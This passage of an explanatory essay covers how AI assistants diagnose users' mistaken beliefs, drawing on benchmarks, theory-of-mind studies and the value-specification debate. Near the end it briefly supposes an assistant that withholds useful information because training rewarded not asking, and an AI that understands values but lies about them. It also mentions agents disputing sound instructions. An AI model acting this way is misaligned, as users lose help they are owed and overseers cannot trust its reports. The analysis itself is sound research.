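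Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that an assistant that asks more questions does not necessarily ask better ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone assistants a user's history and a request with details missing. The assistant can infer some of these details from the history but must ask the user for the rest. This makes it possible to count unnecessary questions, which was not possible with earlier benchmarks.

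*EComAgentBench* (2026) tests shopping assistants on requirements the user hasn't stated openly. OpenAI's GPT models asked the user something almost immediately, and GPT-5.4 did so in every task. Models such as Claude Opus and Kimi searched the shop 15 to 17 times and asked the user in only 10 to 20 per cent of tasks. The GPT models finished more tasks within the step limit but did no better on the hidden requirements. Across seven models, average accuracy fell from 51.8 per cent with at most one hidden requirement to 27.2 per cent with three or more. Nearly all the models had read the user's profile, so their failures came mostly from not using what they had found. In the formula, a question can't raise q much if the assistant doesn't know how to use the answer.

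### Letting a language model ask

Language models have made asking much more flexible, because they can write their own questions and interpret free-form answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict their judgements about new cases. The interviews covered which articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. For comparison, other participants described their preferences in a short paragraph or labelled ready-made examples.

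In the study of 388 participants, the interviews often gave GPT-4 better information than the written descriptions or labels did. Participants also found the interviews less effort, and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Nobody had given GPT-4 an explicit model of beliefs or biases, which supports the view that an assistant can do without one. But GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may already have had an implicit model.

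The test also rewarded agreement with whatever people said they wanted. An interviewer could therefore score well with a user who wrongly thinks there is no early train, even if it never mentioned trains.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested language models on users who are mistaken. In their example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to charge a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The experiments used 100 planning problems from each of five standard domains, such as stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers. Each true goal contained two to six facts. As in Mechergui and Sreedharan's work, the robot received only part of the goal, while the user was mistaken about the starting situation.

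The language models were given the robot's and the user's versions of the problem, along with the plan the user expected the robot to follow, and had to list the complete goal. None of the four models asked a question without being told to. But the prompts requested a final answer in a fixed format, so replying with a question would have broken the instructions, which weakens the evidence that these models tend not to ask.

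Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to write questions. Gemma wrote two per problem on average, Qwen four and Mistral six. A fifth model, a version of DeepSeek, played the user and answered the questions, knowing the true goal. The three models then tried again with the answers. The table shows the percentage of problems in which they listed exactly the right goal, before and after the questions, for two wordings of the request.

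| Domain | Gemma, first wording | Gemma, second wording | Qwen, first wording | Qwen, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
| Satellite | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

In this second round, Blocksworld was the only domain where Mistral completed enough problems to report. Its score there rose from 3 to 7 per cent with the first wording and from 3 to 15 per cent with the second. The other models also failed to finish some problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger changes included both gains and losses, with Gemma's score in Blocksworld more than tripling after the questions and Qwen's score in Rovers falling from 52 to 37 per cent with the first wording.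 One likely reason for the losses is that the models more often added goals the user didn't have. With the first wording, Gemma did this in 17 per cent of its answers before the questions and 33 per cent after them, and Qwen's rate rose from 11 to 36 per cent.

The simulated user made the task both easier and harder than a real user might. It often recited the whole goal, so the model only had to copy it. At other times it gave false information. For example, it said that the robot's list of goals was complete when it wasn't. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of asking from the quality of the answers. All the models were also fairly small, and Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial ones.

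With the penalties used earlier, even Gemma's improvement in Blocksworld barely justifies asking. Acting without asking is right 13 per cent of the time and loses 4.35 on average. Asking its two questions in one message, with a penalty of 1, would reduce the average loss to 3.9, but a penalty of 1 for each question would raise it to 4.9. For Qwen in Rovers, asking would increase the loss even if questions carried no penalty.

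### When users don't know the answer

DeepSeek could look up the true goal, but real users may not know why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and heavily favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues later found a similar effect, which they called choice blindness. They asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they hadn't picked.

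Such errors can make a question worthless. With the same figures as before, asking a user who names the true cause 70 per cent of the time reduces the average loss from 3 to 2.5. If the user is right only 55 per cent of the time and the assistant simply believes them, asking raises the average loss to 3.25.

These experiments don't show that people's reports are always wrong. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choice. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are thinking about at the time, but do worse when they have to reconstruct causes afterwards. A user who believes there is no train can probably say so, because that only requires reporting a belief, not explaining what caused the cancellation. An assistant should therefore get better answers by asking "How were you planning to get to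 the airport?" straight after the cancellation than by asking "Why did you cancel?" a month later.

Sometimes the user has no preference to report yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say how much of it they want. In their study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as price and material. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After seeing examples, they could state a preference in 85 per cent of cases, and after an explanation in 75 per cent. Apart from gender, no feature was equally easy for everyone, so a shopping assistant can't use one fixed list of which features need explaining.

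Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who form some preferences only after seeing suitable examples or explanations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a shopper's full preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time. When it had to help the shopper form them over five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6 per cent of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 per cent for clothes, films or books. The simulation assumes that each shopper has one right item from the start. A real shopper's taste may depend on which examples the assistant shows, in which case there may be no right item to find.

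### What asking leaves the assistant to understand

The assistant could largely find out why the user cancelled the flight with a single message: "The 06:10 flight is direct, and a train reaches the airport at five. Do you still want the later one?" A user who wants to sleep will say yes. One who was wrong about the train or the stops can go back to the cheap flight, and one whose plans have changed can say so. A travel company could send this message to everyone who cancels an early flight. The assistant wouldn't need to estimate anyone's beliefs, impatience or memory, which is most of what the inverse-planning models were built to do.

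But whoever wrote the message had to know that travellers overlook early trains and misread confirmations. That knowledge is a small model of people, even if it takes up only two sentences in a template. A designer can write such templates for flights because travellers make many of the same mistakes. Nobody could write one for every misunderstanding that might arise in a user's inbox, so an assistant with broader duties would have to think of the likely ones itself. To decide whether to ask, it would also need some idea of how often its guesses are wrong and how far to trust the answers.

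A user who takes the wrong flight without complaint never gets the message, because nothing triggers it. The message also fails with the user who cancelled on impulse, because they will sincerely say they want the later flight and then change their mind the next morning.

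## How well do current language models diagnose mismatches?

Language models seem well suited to identifying misunderstandings that no designer has listed, because they learn from so much writing about people and their mistakes. *BASIS* tests whether they use this knowledge when a request is based on a false belief.

Its main example is the earlier one of the error message about a missing software module. The developer asks the assistant to reinstall the package, but the package is already on the machine, and the program is running in a different Python environment (a separate set of installed software). A good assistant would check which environment is active and switch to the one that has the package. As with the cancelled flight, the request makes sense given what the user believes, but it doesn't get them what they want.

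The benchmark has 390 such cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. Language models wrote the cases, and people rated their quality. In one culture case, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube. A model called InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture. GPT-5 corrected the cook's assumption and described a better way to prepare the paste.

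The researchers tested six models under two conditions. In the separate condition, a model gets three independent requests, which ask what the user believes, what sort of person they are, and how the model would help. The request for help doesn't mention beliefs, and the model can't see its other two answers. In the guided condition, the model gets a single request to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. The amount of earlier conversation the model sees in this condition also varies, from none to ten turns.

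For each case, one language model turned the right answer into a checklist of yes-or-no points, and a second model marked which points a response covered. A score of 20 therefore means that responses covered a fifth of the points on average, not that they solved a fifth of the cases. Human experts checked 300 cases and agreed with the second model's scores 83 to 87 per cent of the time.

On the preference cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.4 for its solutions when simply asked for help, 29.4 when told to infer the user's beliefs first, and 78.4 when also given ten turns of history. The table shows each model's average solution score across the four domains.

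| Model | Simply asked to help | Told to infer beliefs first | Told to infer beliefs, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The instruction helped every model on average, though not in every domain. Claude Sonnet 5's score on the preference cases, for example, fell from 31.9 to 27.5. Conversation history helped much more, mostly in the first five turns. But no model received the history without the instruction, so we don't know how much of the final score an assistant would reach from the history alone. The results also don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026, so they may understate what the best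 assistants can do.

### Is it the belief that helps?

The instruction might help only because it makes a model think for longer. To check this, *BASIS* compared the instruction with step-by-step prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers but doesn't mention the user's mind. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 24.4 to only 26.0, while the instruction about beliefs raised it to 37.5. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 20.7 with step-by-step prompting and 31.2 with the instruction about beliefs.

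In a second check, the researchers added the user's true belief and background to the prompt, then replaced them with those of a user from another case. The correct information generally improved the solutions, while the wrong user's information lowered the average for every model tested. This suggests that a model's information about the user's beliefs affects its solutions. But the user's belief is also a clue to the technical problem, which weakens this as evidence about understanding minds. Anyone who knows that the users in the test are mistaken, and learns that one of them thinks a package is missing, will guess that the package is there.

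The scoring may also favour the guided condition. Under the instructions for writing the checklists, a response must explicitly refute the user's misconception. An assistant that switched to the right environment without explaining the error would fix it but could lose points. A model that has just written out the user's belief is more likely to mention that the belief is false.

Training can also improve performance. The researchers used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and rewarded it for inferring the user's belief and background and for solving the problem. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in every domain. In one case, a developer blamed wrong certificate paths for a failed database connection. The original model suggested tidying up the paths, while the trained one found that the program never passed its security settings to the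 database tool. The training data contained no culture cases, so the 9-point gain in that domain suggests that the model learned something fairly general. But the largest reward was for the solution, so the experiment doesn't show that better inferences about beliefs produced the gains.

All 390 users in the benchmark hold a false belief, so an assistant would not be penalized for assuming that every user is mistaken, even though this would make it very frustrating to work with. The benchmark measures how well a model identifies users' false beliefs, but not how often it would attribute one to a user who has none.

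### What happens in real coding sessions

The same researchers looked at how often real requests have this problem. They randomly selected 100 conversations of more than eight turns between developers and coding agents from a collection called SWE-Chat. Software experts read each conversation and judged whether the developer's instruction was enough to complete the task. They found 53 instructions complete and correct, 24 incomplete, 14 incorrect, and 9 both incomplete and incorrect.

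In 25 of the 47 flawed cases, the experts traced the flaw to the developer's limited view of the project, and in another 17 to the developer's preferences, experience or assumptions. Following the instruction exactly would not have finished the job in any of the 47 cases, and in 19 of them it could not have met the real requirements at all.

The agents followed the flawed instruction literally in 22 of the 47 cases. In 16, they asked for clarification but accepted the developer's mistaken view of the problem. In only 9 (19.1 per cent) did they recognise what was wrong and adapt. Asking for clarification is therefore not always useful. If the developer wrongly thinks a package is missing, for example, asking "Which version should I install?" is clear but leads both of them further from the solution.

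These figures are rough. With only 47 cases, the true rate of recognition could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third. Long conversations may also contain more problems than short ones, since a request that works at once often ends the conversation. The experts could read the whole exchange before deciding what the developer had needed, while the agent had to respond during it. Still, assistants usually took a mistaken request at face value in both *BASIS* and the coding sessions.

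### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Models sometimes describe a user's belief better than they act on it. In the separate condition of *BASIS*, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 57 per cent of the points about the user's belief in the software cases, but only 24 per cent of the points about the solution. The two checklists are different, so one may simply be harder. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by asking three questions about the same short story.

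Gu and colleagues tested 21 language models with questions about stories. In one story, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and a shopper called Mary carries it to the supermarket till. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Gu and colleagues say that the first question tests explicit theory of mind, which means recognising a mental state, and the other two test applied theory of mind, which means using it. They generated 3,600 stories with language models and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all judged valid in every part. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

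| Model | Recognises what the person knows | Predicts what they will do | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When prompted to think step by step, it gave the same answer. Its reasoning started with the snake and the danger of helping Emily, but didn't address how the neighbour could have known what was in the toolbox. A flight assistant would make the same mistake if it predicted a user's choices from the true timetable rather than from the user's beliefs about it.

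The recognition scores probably overstate the models' understanding. The main character is unaware of the crucial fact in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8, while a larger model from the same family scored only 62.1, which is hard to explain if the question measures only understanding. The judgement question has a different weakness, because someone might call it unreasonable to buy mouldy crisps simply because it is a bad thing to do, without meaning that Mary should have known better. The prediction question has neither problem, and it still shows a large gap.

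Reminders narrowed this gap. When Gu and colleagues included the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt, GPT-4o's prediction accuracy rose from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent. Claude's judgement accuracy rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2 per cent. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped, and GPT-4o's prediction accuracy fell slightly, to 47.3 per cent.

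*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even wider gap on the same stories. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2 per cent, and adding a brief round of training on a solved example before each question raised it to 69.7 per cent. Putting a solved example in the prompt instead raised the model's accuracy on predictions to 66.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy on judgements from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

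Gu and colleagues had tested the same model and reported 88.1 per cent for recognition, 38.5 for prediction and 54.6 for judgement. Differences this large suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers present the questions and extract the answers.

All three models in the 2026 study are small, and Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, so the study's scores are weak evidence about the assistants people now use. The newest model in Gu and colleagues' results, GPT-5 from August 2025, reasons before answering but predicted behaviour correctly only 64.4 per cent of the time. The benchmark of mistaken requests is better evidence about the models of 2026, and there too a prompt about beliefs improved what models did.

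### Do theory-of-mind tests measure the wrong thing?

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken. Psychologists can test people by asking them to predict what someone will do, because people who can make the prediction normally also use it, but Riemer and colleagues say we can't assume this of language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, meaning how much less the model earns over all the rounds than it would have earned with the best possible response to its partner.

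Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper earns 1 per round, while one who chooses evenly among the three moves averages 0, a regret of 1. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92 per cent of the time but had a regret of 0.86 per round. Playing the winning reply to its own predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.12. A small program that tries different moves and records what worked had a regret of 0.08.

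A model can also choose good moves without reliably predicting its opponent's. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before answering, had a regret of only 0.07 against the same kind of opponent, although it predicted the opponent's moves correctly just 64 per cent of the time. When the opponent responded to the model's moves, the model's regret rose to 0.91. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither predicting well nor playing well guarantees the other.

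Riemer and colleagues also answer two objections. Game theorists might say that an artificial player should choose a strategy that no opponent can exploit, such as picking rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, instead of adapting to the opponent it faces. Riemer and colleagues accept this for systems that deal only with other ideal players, but people aren't ideal players. The objection is even weaker for a flight assistant, since the user isn't trying to beat it.

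The other objection is that some assistants only need to give advice. A person who asks why a colleague seems upset wants a good explanation and will decide for themselves what to do. Riemer and colleagues agree that literal theory of mind can be enough here. Diagnosing a mismatch is closer to giving advice, and functional theory of mind matters once the assistant must also repair the mismatch.

One of Riemer and colleagues' own experiments poses a harder problem for their argument. They told Llama-3 70B which move the opponent was about to make, and it still had a regret of 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed winning as much as possible. If a player knows the opponent will play rock and still doesn't play paper, the failure isn't in understanding the opponent. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to reason over long records of play. The test may therefore reveal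 a general weakness in acting on information, which newer models may have largely overcome.

The program that remembers what worked scores very well without attributing mental states to anyone. A good functional score therefore doesn't prove understanding, just as a good prediction doesn't prove competence. This is partly good news for an assistant, because it doesn't need a theory of mind to adapt to a user whose habits are as regular as those of the program's opponent.

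*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still raises this complaint. It calls the problem the knowing-doing gap and treats it as deeper than the earlier concern that models might have seen the test stories in their training data. Researchers addressed that concern by testing models on new stories that couldn't have been in the training data, and on one such test GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. So even a model's knowledge of what people believe may be less reliable than a score of 98 per cent suggests.

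### A shortfall of ability or of use?

Saxena and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to the behaviour it produces, which would call for better models. Or they may have that reasoning but not use it unless prompted, which would call for better prompts. The researchers conclude that models can recover much of the lost performance, but that this doesn't rule out a real lack of ability.

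On short stories with one hidden fact, models seem to fail mostly because they don't use what they have inferred. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions became almost perfect when the prompt repeated something it had already said. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) gives a similar example from a negotiation over camping supplies. A model correctly infers that the other side wants firewood, but offers water when told only to continue the negotiation. It makes a sensible offer when told to consider the other side's mental state.

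Li, Shi and Deng also looked for this knowledge inside two small models. They copied a model's internal activity at one layer while it read a conversation, inserted it into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what the speakers wanted and believed. The answers were best when the activity came from the first few layers, which the researchers take to mean that early layers encode mental states. But early layers stay close to the words of the conversation, so the second copy may have received the text and worked out the answer itself. Even with activity from the early layers, the models correctly identified the beliefs of speakers in the negotiations only about a quarter of the time.

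A reminder can also give a model part of the answer, as well as prompting it to use what it knows. Telling the model that Mary doesn't know about the mould identifies the one belief that matters. The equivalent for the cancelled flight would be "Remember that the user may not know about the early train", and anyone who could write that would already have made most of the diagnosis. The instruction in *BASIS* is a fairer test because it doesn't specify which belief to look for.

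By that test, failure to use an existing ability is the smaller part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score rose by 13 points when the request included an instruction to infer the user's beliefs, and by another 31 when the model could also read ten turns of conversation. That left it 32 points short of a full checklist. The 31 points reflect missing evidence rather than a lack of ability or a failure to use it, since nobody can diagnose a cause that has left no trace. The split is approximate because the instruction and the history may have increased each other's effect.

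Some of the remaining 32 points probably reflect ability. Even when asked directly and given ten turns of conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 69 per cent of the points about what the user believed. The shortfall is larger in smaller models. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a selection of other models' inferences about the user, its solutions to the culture cases improved by 12.6 points, so it must have missed something the other models had inferred.

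Beliefs that change over time are harder still. Saxena and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on DynToM, a benchmark of questions about how a person's mental state changes from one scene to the next. The model answered 15.9 per cent of these questions correctly, and only 26.8 per cent after seeing solved examples.

Choosing when to act adds to the difficulty. In *MindHelper*, a robot in a simulated home has to watch a person continuously and step in only when a false belief or an unstated goal holds them up. Models that looked at the scene and chose an action at every step intervened correctly less than 12.05 per cent of the time. The paper's system keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are, and decides at each step whether to update the records, reason, act or do nothing. This raised the rate to 36.6 per cent. The robot still got it wrong most of the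 time, but the gain from better record-keeping suggests that the models had been making poor use of what they saw.

So better prompts and record-keeping are worth having now, but they won't be enough. They can also lead agents to dispute sound instructions, a drawback these tests don't measure. Suppose a standing instruction to look for false beliefs led coding agents to catch 60 per cent of flawed instructions instead of 19 per cent, but also to dispute a fifth of the sound ones. In 100 sessions like those from SWE-Chat, they would catch about 19 more flawed instructions and dispute about 11 sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each developer minds being second-guessed.

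### Explaining a correction after the fact

In the tests so far, the assistant starts with a request or a scene and has to find the false belief or goal behind it. The flight assistant has a harder task. Its user has reversed something it did, and it must work out whether the reversal came from a preference, a mistake, an impulse or a change of plan. Writing assistants face the same task whenever a user edits a draft.

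*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for learning from such edits. The assistant writes a draft, and the user changes it. If the changes are very small, the assistant keeps the preference it was using. If they are larger, a language model infers the preference that would best explain them, and the assistant stores it in words, such as "bullet points, brief". For the next document, the assistant retrieves the preferences inferred from the most similar earlier documents, combines them and uses the result to write the new draft.

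Gao and colleagues tested the method over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 played the user. It had a fixed preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and an informal tone for emails to friends, and it edited only drafts that didn't match that preference. The assistant was not told the document's type. The method required less editing in total than the alternatives, and the preferences it inferred were often close to the real ones.

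The method assumes that a hidden preference drives every edit. Gao and colleagues note that real users may make edits that don't fit their preferences, but the simulated user never misreads a draft or changes a correct date to a wrong one. Such a learner would treat the cancelled flight as an edit, then infer and store a preference that explains it, such as "prefers later departures". It would probably keep that preference for as long as the user's false belief lasted.

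Two features limit the damage. The assistant applies a preference only in situations similar to the one it came from, so a mistaken preference for late flights is less likely to affect how it schedules breakfast meetings. It also stores preferences in ordinary words, so the user can read "prefers later departures" and delete it. But that only works if the user looks and recognises the entry as wrong. Someone who thinks late flights are the only practical option might leave it there.

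Every correction in Gao and colleagues' test comes from a preference, while every request in *BASIS* comes from a mistake. Neither these two benchmarks nor *SimpleToM* and *MindHelper* test whether an assistant can distinguish different causes of the same correction, so their results don't show how well current models would do this.

A suitable test wouldn't be hard to write. It could include five versions of the cancelled flight, one for each cause. The cancellation would be the same in each, but a single clue elsewhere would point to the cause, such as a failed search for trains or a meeting that has moved to the afternoon. A few more versions should contain no clue, so that the right response is to ask. The test would score both the cause the assistant names and the flight it books next time. An assistant that treated every correction as a preference would name the right cause in only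 one of the five versions with a clue, as would one that always suspected a false belief about trains.

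## How can an assistant understand people before it has learned what they value?

An assistant that treats every correction as a preference needs to learn that people sometimes act on mistakes. But it would have to learn this from its users' behaviour, which it already interprets as showing what they want. Suppose a flight assistant assumes that users know the train timetables. A user cancels a 06:10 flight because they think there is no early train to the airport, and the assistant infers that they want to sleep later. It asks why they cancelled, and the user says "It was too early", which seems to confirm the inference. When a friend tells the user about the train and they start taking early flights, the assistant concludes that their tastes have changed, so it still sees no evidence against its assumption.

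This is the bootstrapping problem. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. To correct what it has learned about a user's values, an assistant must diagnose mismatches.
2. Diagnosis needs a human model.
3. The assistant has to learn its human model, because nobody can write down a complete one.
4. An assistant whose human model is wrong will misread the evidence that would correct it.

If all four hold, an assistant with a bad human model can't repair its values, and it can't repair the human model either.

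The first premise is too strong, since an assistant can fix a wrong date by checking its own records, and a user can overrule a booking without explaining why. The second premise is true in a weak sense, because even a template message about trains contains a small model of travellers. The third is true of any assistant with broad duties, but it is a problem only if the assistant must learn about people from the same behaviour it is trying to interpret.

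Premise 4 is the weakest. An assistant with a wrong model will certainly misread some evidence, but the argument requires it to misread so much that its errors never shrink. Suppose the assistant is almost sure that its user knows about the train and values sleep at 90 euros, and gives a probability of only 0.01 to the alternative, that the user values sleep at 10 euros and thinks there is no train. In the earlier calculation, the second kind of user has a 0.88 probability of accepting the 06:10 flight with a free taxi, and the first kind has a 0.12 probability. One acceptance raises the probability of the alternative from 0.01 to only 0.07, but three raise it to 0.80. If the assistant had started at exactly zero, no number of acceptances would have changed that. Whether an assistant can correct a wrong model therefore depends on how wrong the model is and what evidence the assistant gets.

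### Learning biases instead of assuming them

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a learner can work out how people plan and what they want at the same time. Most learners assume the planner p in Armstrong and Mindermann's equation p(R) = π and solve for the reward function R. Shah and colleagues treated both as unknown. They represented the planner with a neural network that takes a reward function and a map of the task and returns the probability of each move.

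Training can run in two directions. With the rewards held constant, it adjusts the network until the network's moves match the person's. With the network held constant, it adjusts the rewards until the moves match. The theorem about planners and rewards rules out learning both from nothing, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and each needs one more assumption:

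- **Algorithm 1** assumes that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then uses the finished network to infer the rewards in the rest.
- **Algorithm 2** assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate an optimal planner in simulated tasks and makes a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit what the person did.

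A flight assistant could apply the idea behind Algorithm 1 by watching the user book a trip for a colleague who has asked for the cheapest option. If the user overlooks the early train there too, the user's own wish to sleep in can't be the reason, and the assistant can allow for the oversight when they next book for themselves. Algorithm 2 is more like assuming at first that the user chooses well, then revising that assumption later.

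Shah and colleagues tried both on simulated people moving around small grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One person planned optimally. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive like Alice and one sophisticated like Beth. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident and the other underconfident about where a move would take them. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors. The learner was given 8,000 tasks, and for Algorithm 1 it was also given the rewards in 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the learner inferred. The table gives average scores in per cent.

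| Learner | Six people without random errors | Six people with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Algorithm 1 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Algorithm 2 without its starting assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assumes optimal behaviour, with an exact planner instead of a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

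On average, both algorithms beat the learners with fixed assumptions. Comparing Algorithm 2 with the learner in the top row bears directly on premise 4, because Algorithm 2 starts out as that learner and then keeps training. When the person was optimal apart from random errors, the learner that assumed optimality earned 8.5 per cent of the reward. Further training used the evidence to correct this wrong model of the person, and raised the reward to 91.3 per cent.

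The same training failed to recover the person's rewards when it started from an untrained network. This version correctly predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's moves in new grids, against 64 per cent for the version with the starting assumption, but a planner that pursued the rewards that version inferred earned almost nothing. The untrained network had learned a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour but were both wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows is possible.

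Shah and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically than the table supports, that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. For the optimal person, the exact planner earned 98 per cent and Algorithm 1 earned 87. But the exact planner has this advantage only when people make no random errors, and across all twelve people it did worse than either algorithm. Better networks would also reduce the loss.

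The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues call it strong because people have rules of thumb for particular kinds of problem. For example, a user may compare hotels carefully but never check trains. Also, no user will supply 7,000 tasks with known goals. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the learner stays flexible but starts with some of what is already known about human biases.

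### A human model from human writing

Language models start learning about people in pretraining, when developers train them to predict an enormous amount of text. Much of that text describes people who want things, get facts wrong and regret what they did. Representing what a passenger believed helps a model predict the next line of a story about a missed train. The assistant still learns its model of people, as premise 3 requires, but it learns it from other people's writing before it has to interpret anything its user does.

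Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, treats language models as a source of priors for a value learner. He thinks a learner might discover that people make systematic mistakes, since so much writing describes them. He would still teach it the basics of human error from the start, because confusion about this is one of the more likely ways for value learning to go wrong.

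Writing also contains people's judgments of their own choices, which a record of bookings lacks. Travellers write that they should have checked the trains, or that the extra sleep was worth every euro. The theorem about planners and rewards still applies in principle, because the learner has to assume that people roughly mean what they write. But a model that predicts such remarks well has learned many of the normative assumptions that people share, without a designer having to list them.

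Pretraining gives a language model general knowledge of people. In the flight calculation, that knowledge could provide the prior of 0.30 that a user doesn't know about the train, and perhaps the probability that such a user would accept the taxi. It can't tell the assistant whether this particular user knows about the train. It is also incomplete, as the scores on mistaken requests showed. Still, a language model starts far closer to a usable model of people than the untrained network did.

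### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An assistant might correctly predict that a user would want to hear about the train and still not mention it, for example because its training rewarded it for making bookings without asking questions. A good model of people only helps if the assistant uses it to serve the user. A long argument about how much the difference between predicting what users want and acting on it matters followed Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

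In an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. GPT-4 plainly had the common sense the genie lacked, so some people thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should become more optimistic. The usual answer was that the three had always expected AI to understand what people value, and that the hard part was getting it to care about those values.

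Barnett argued that this leaves out a step between understanding values and caring about them. The step is specifying values, which means producing something that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI could understand values but lie about them or say nothing. Barnett cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. GPT-4 already gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant, so Barnett concluded that specification was easier than the institute had thought. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about anything.

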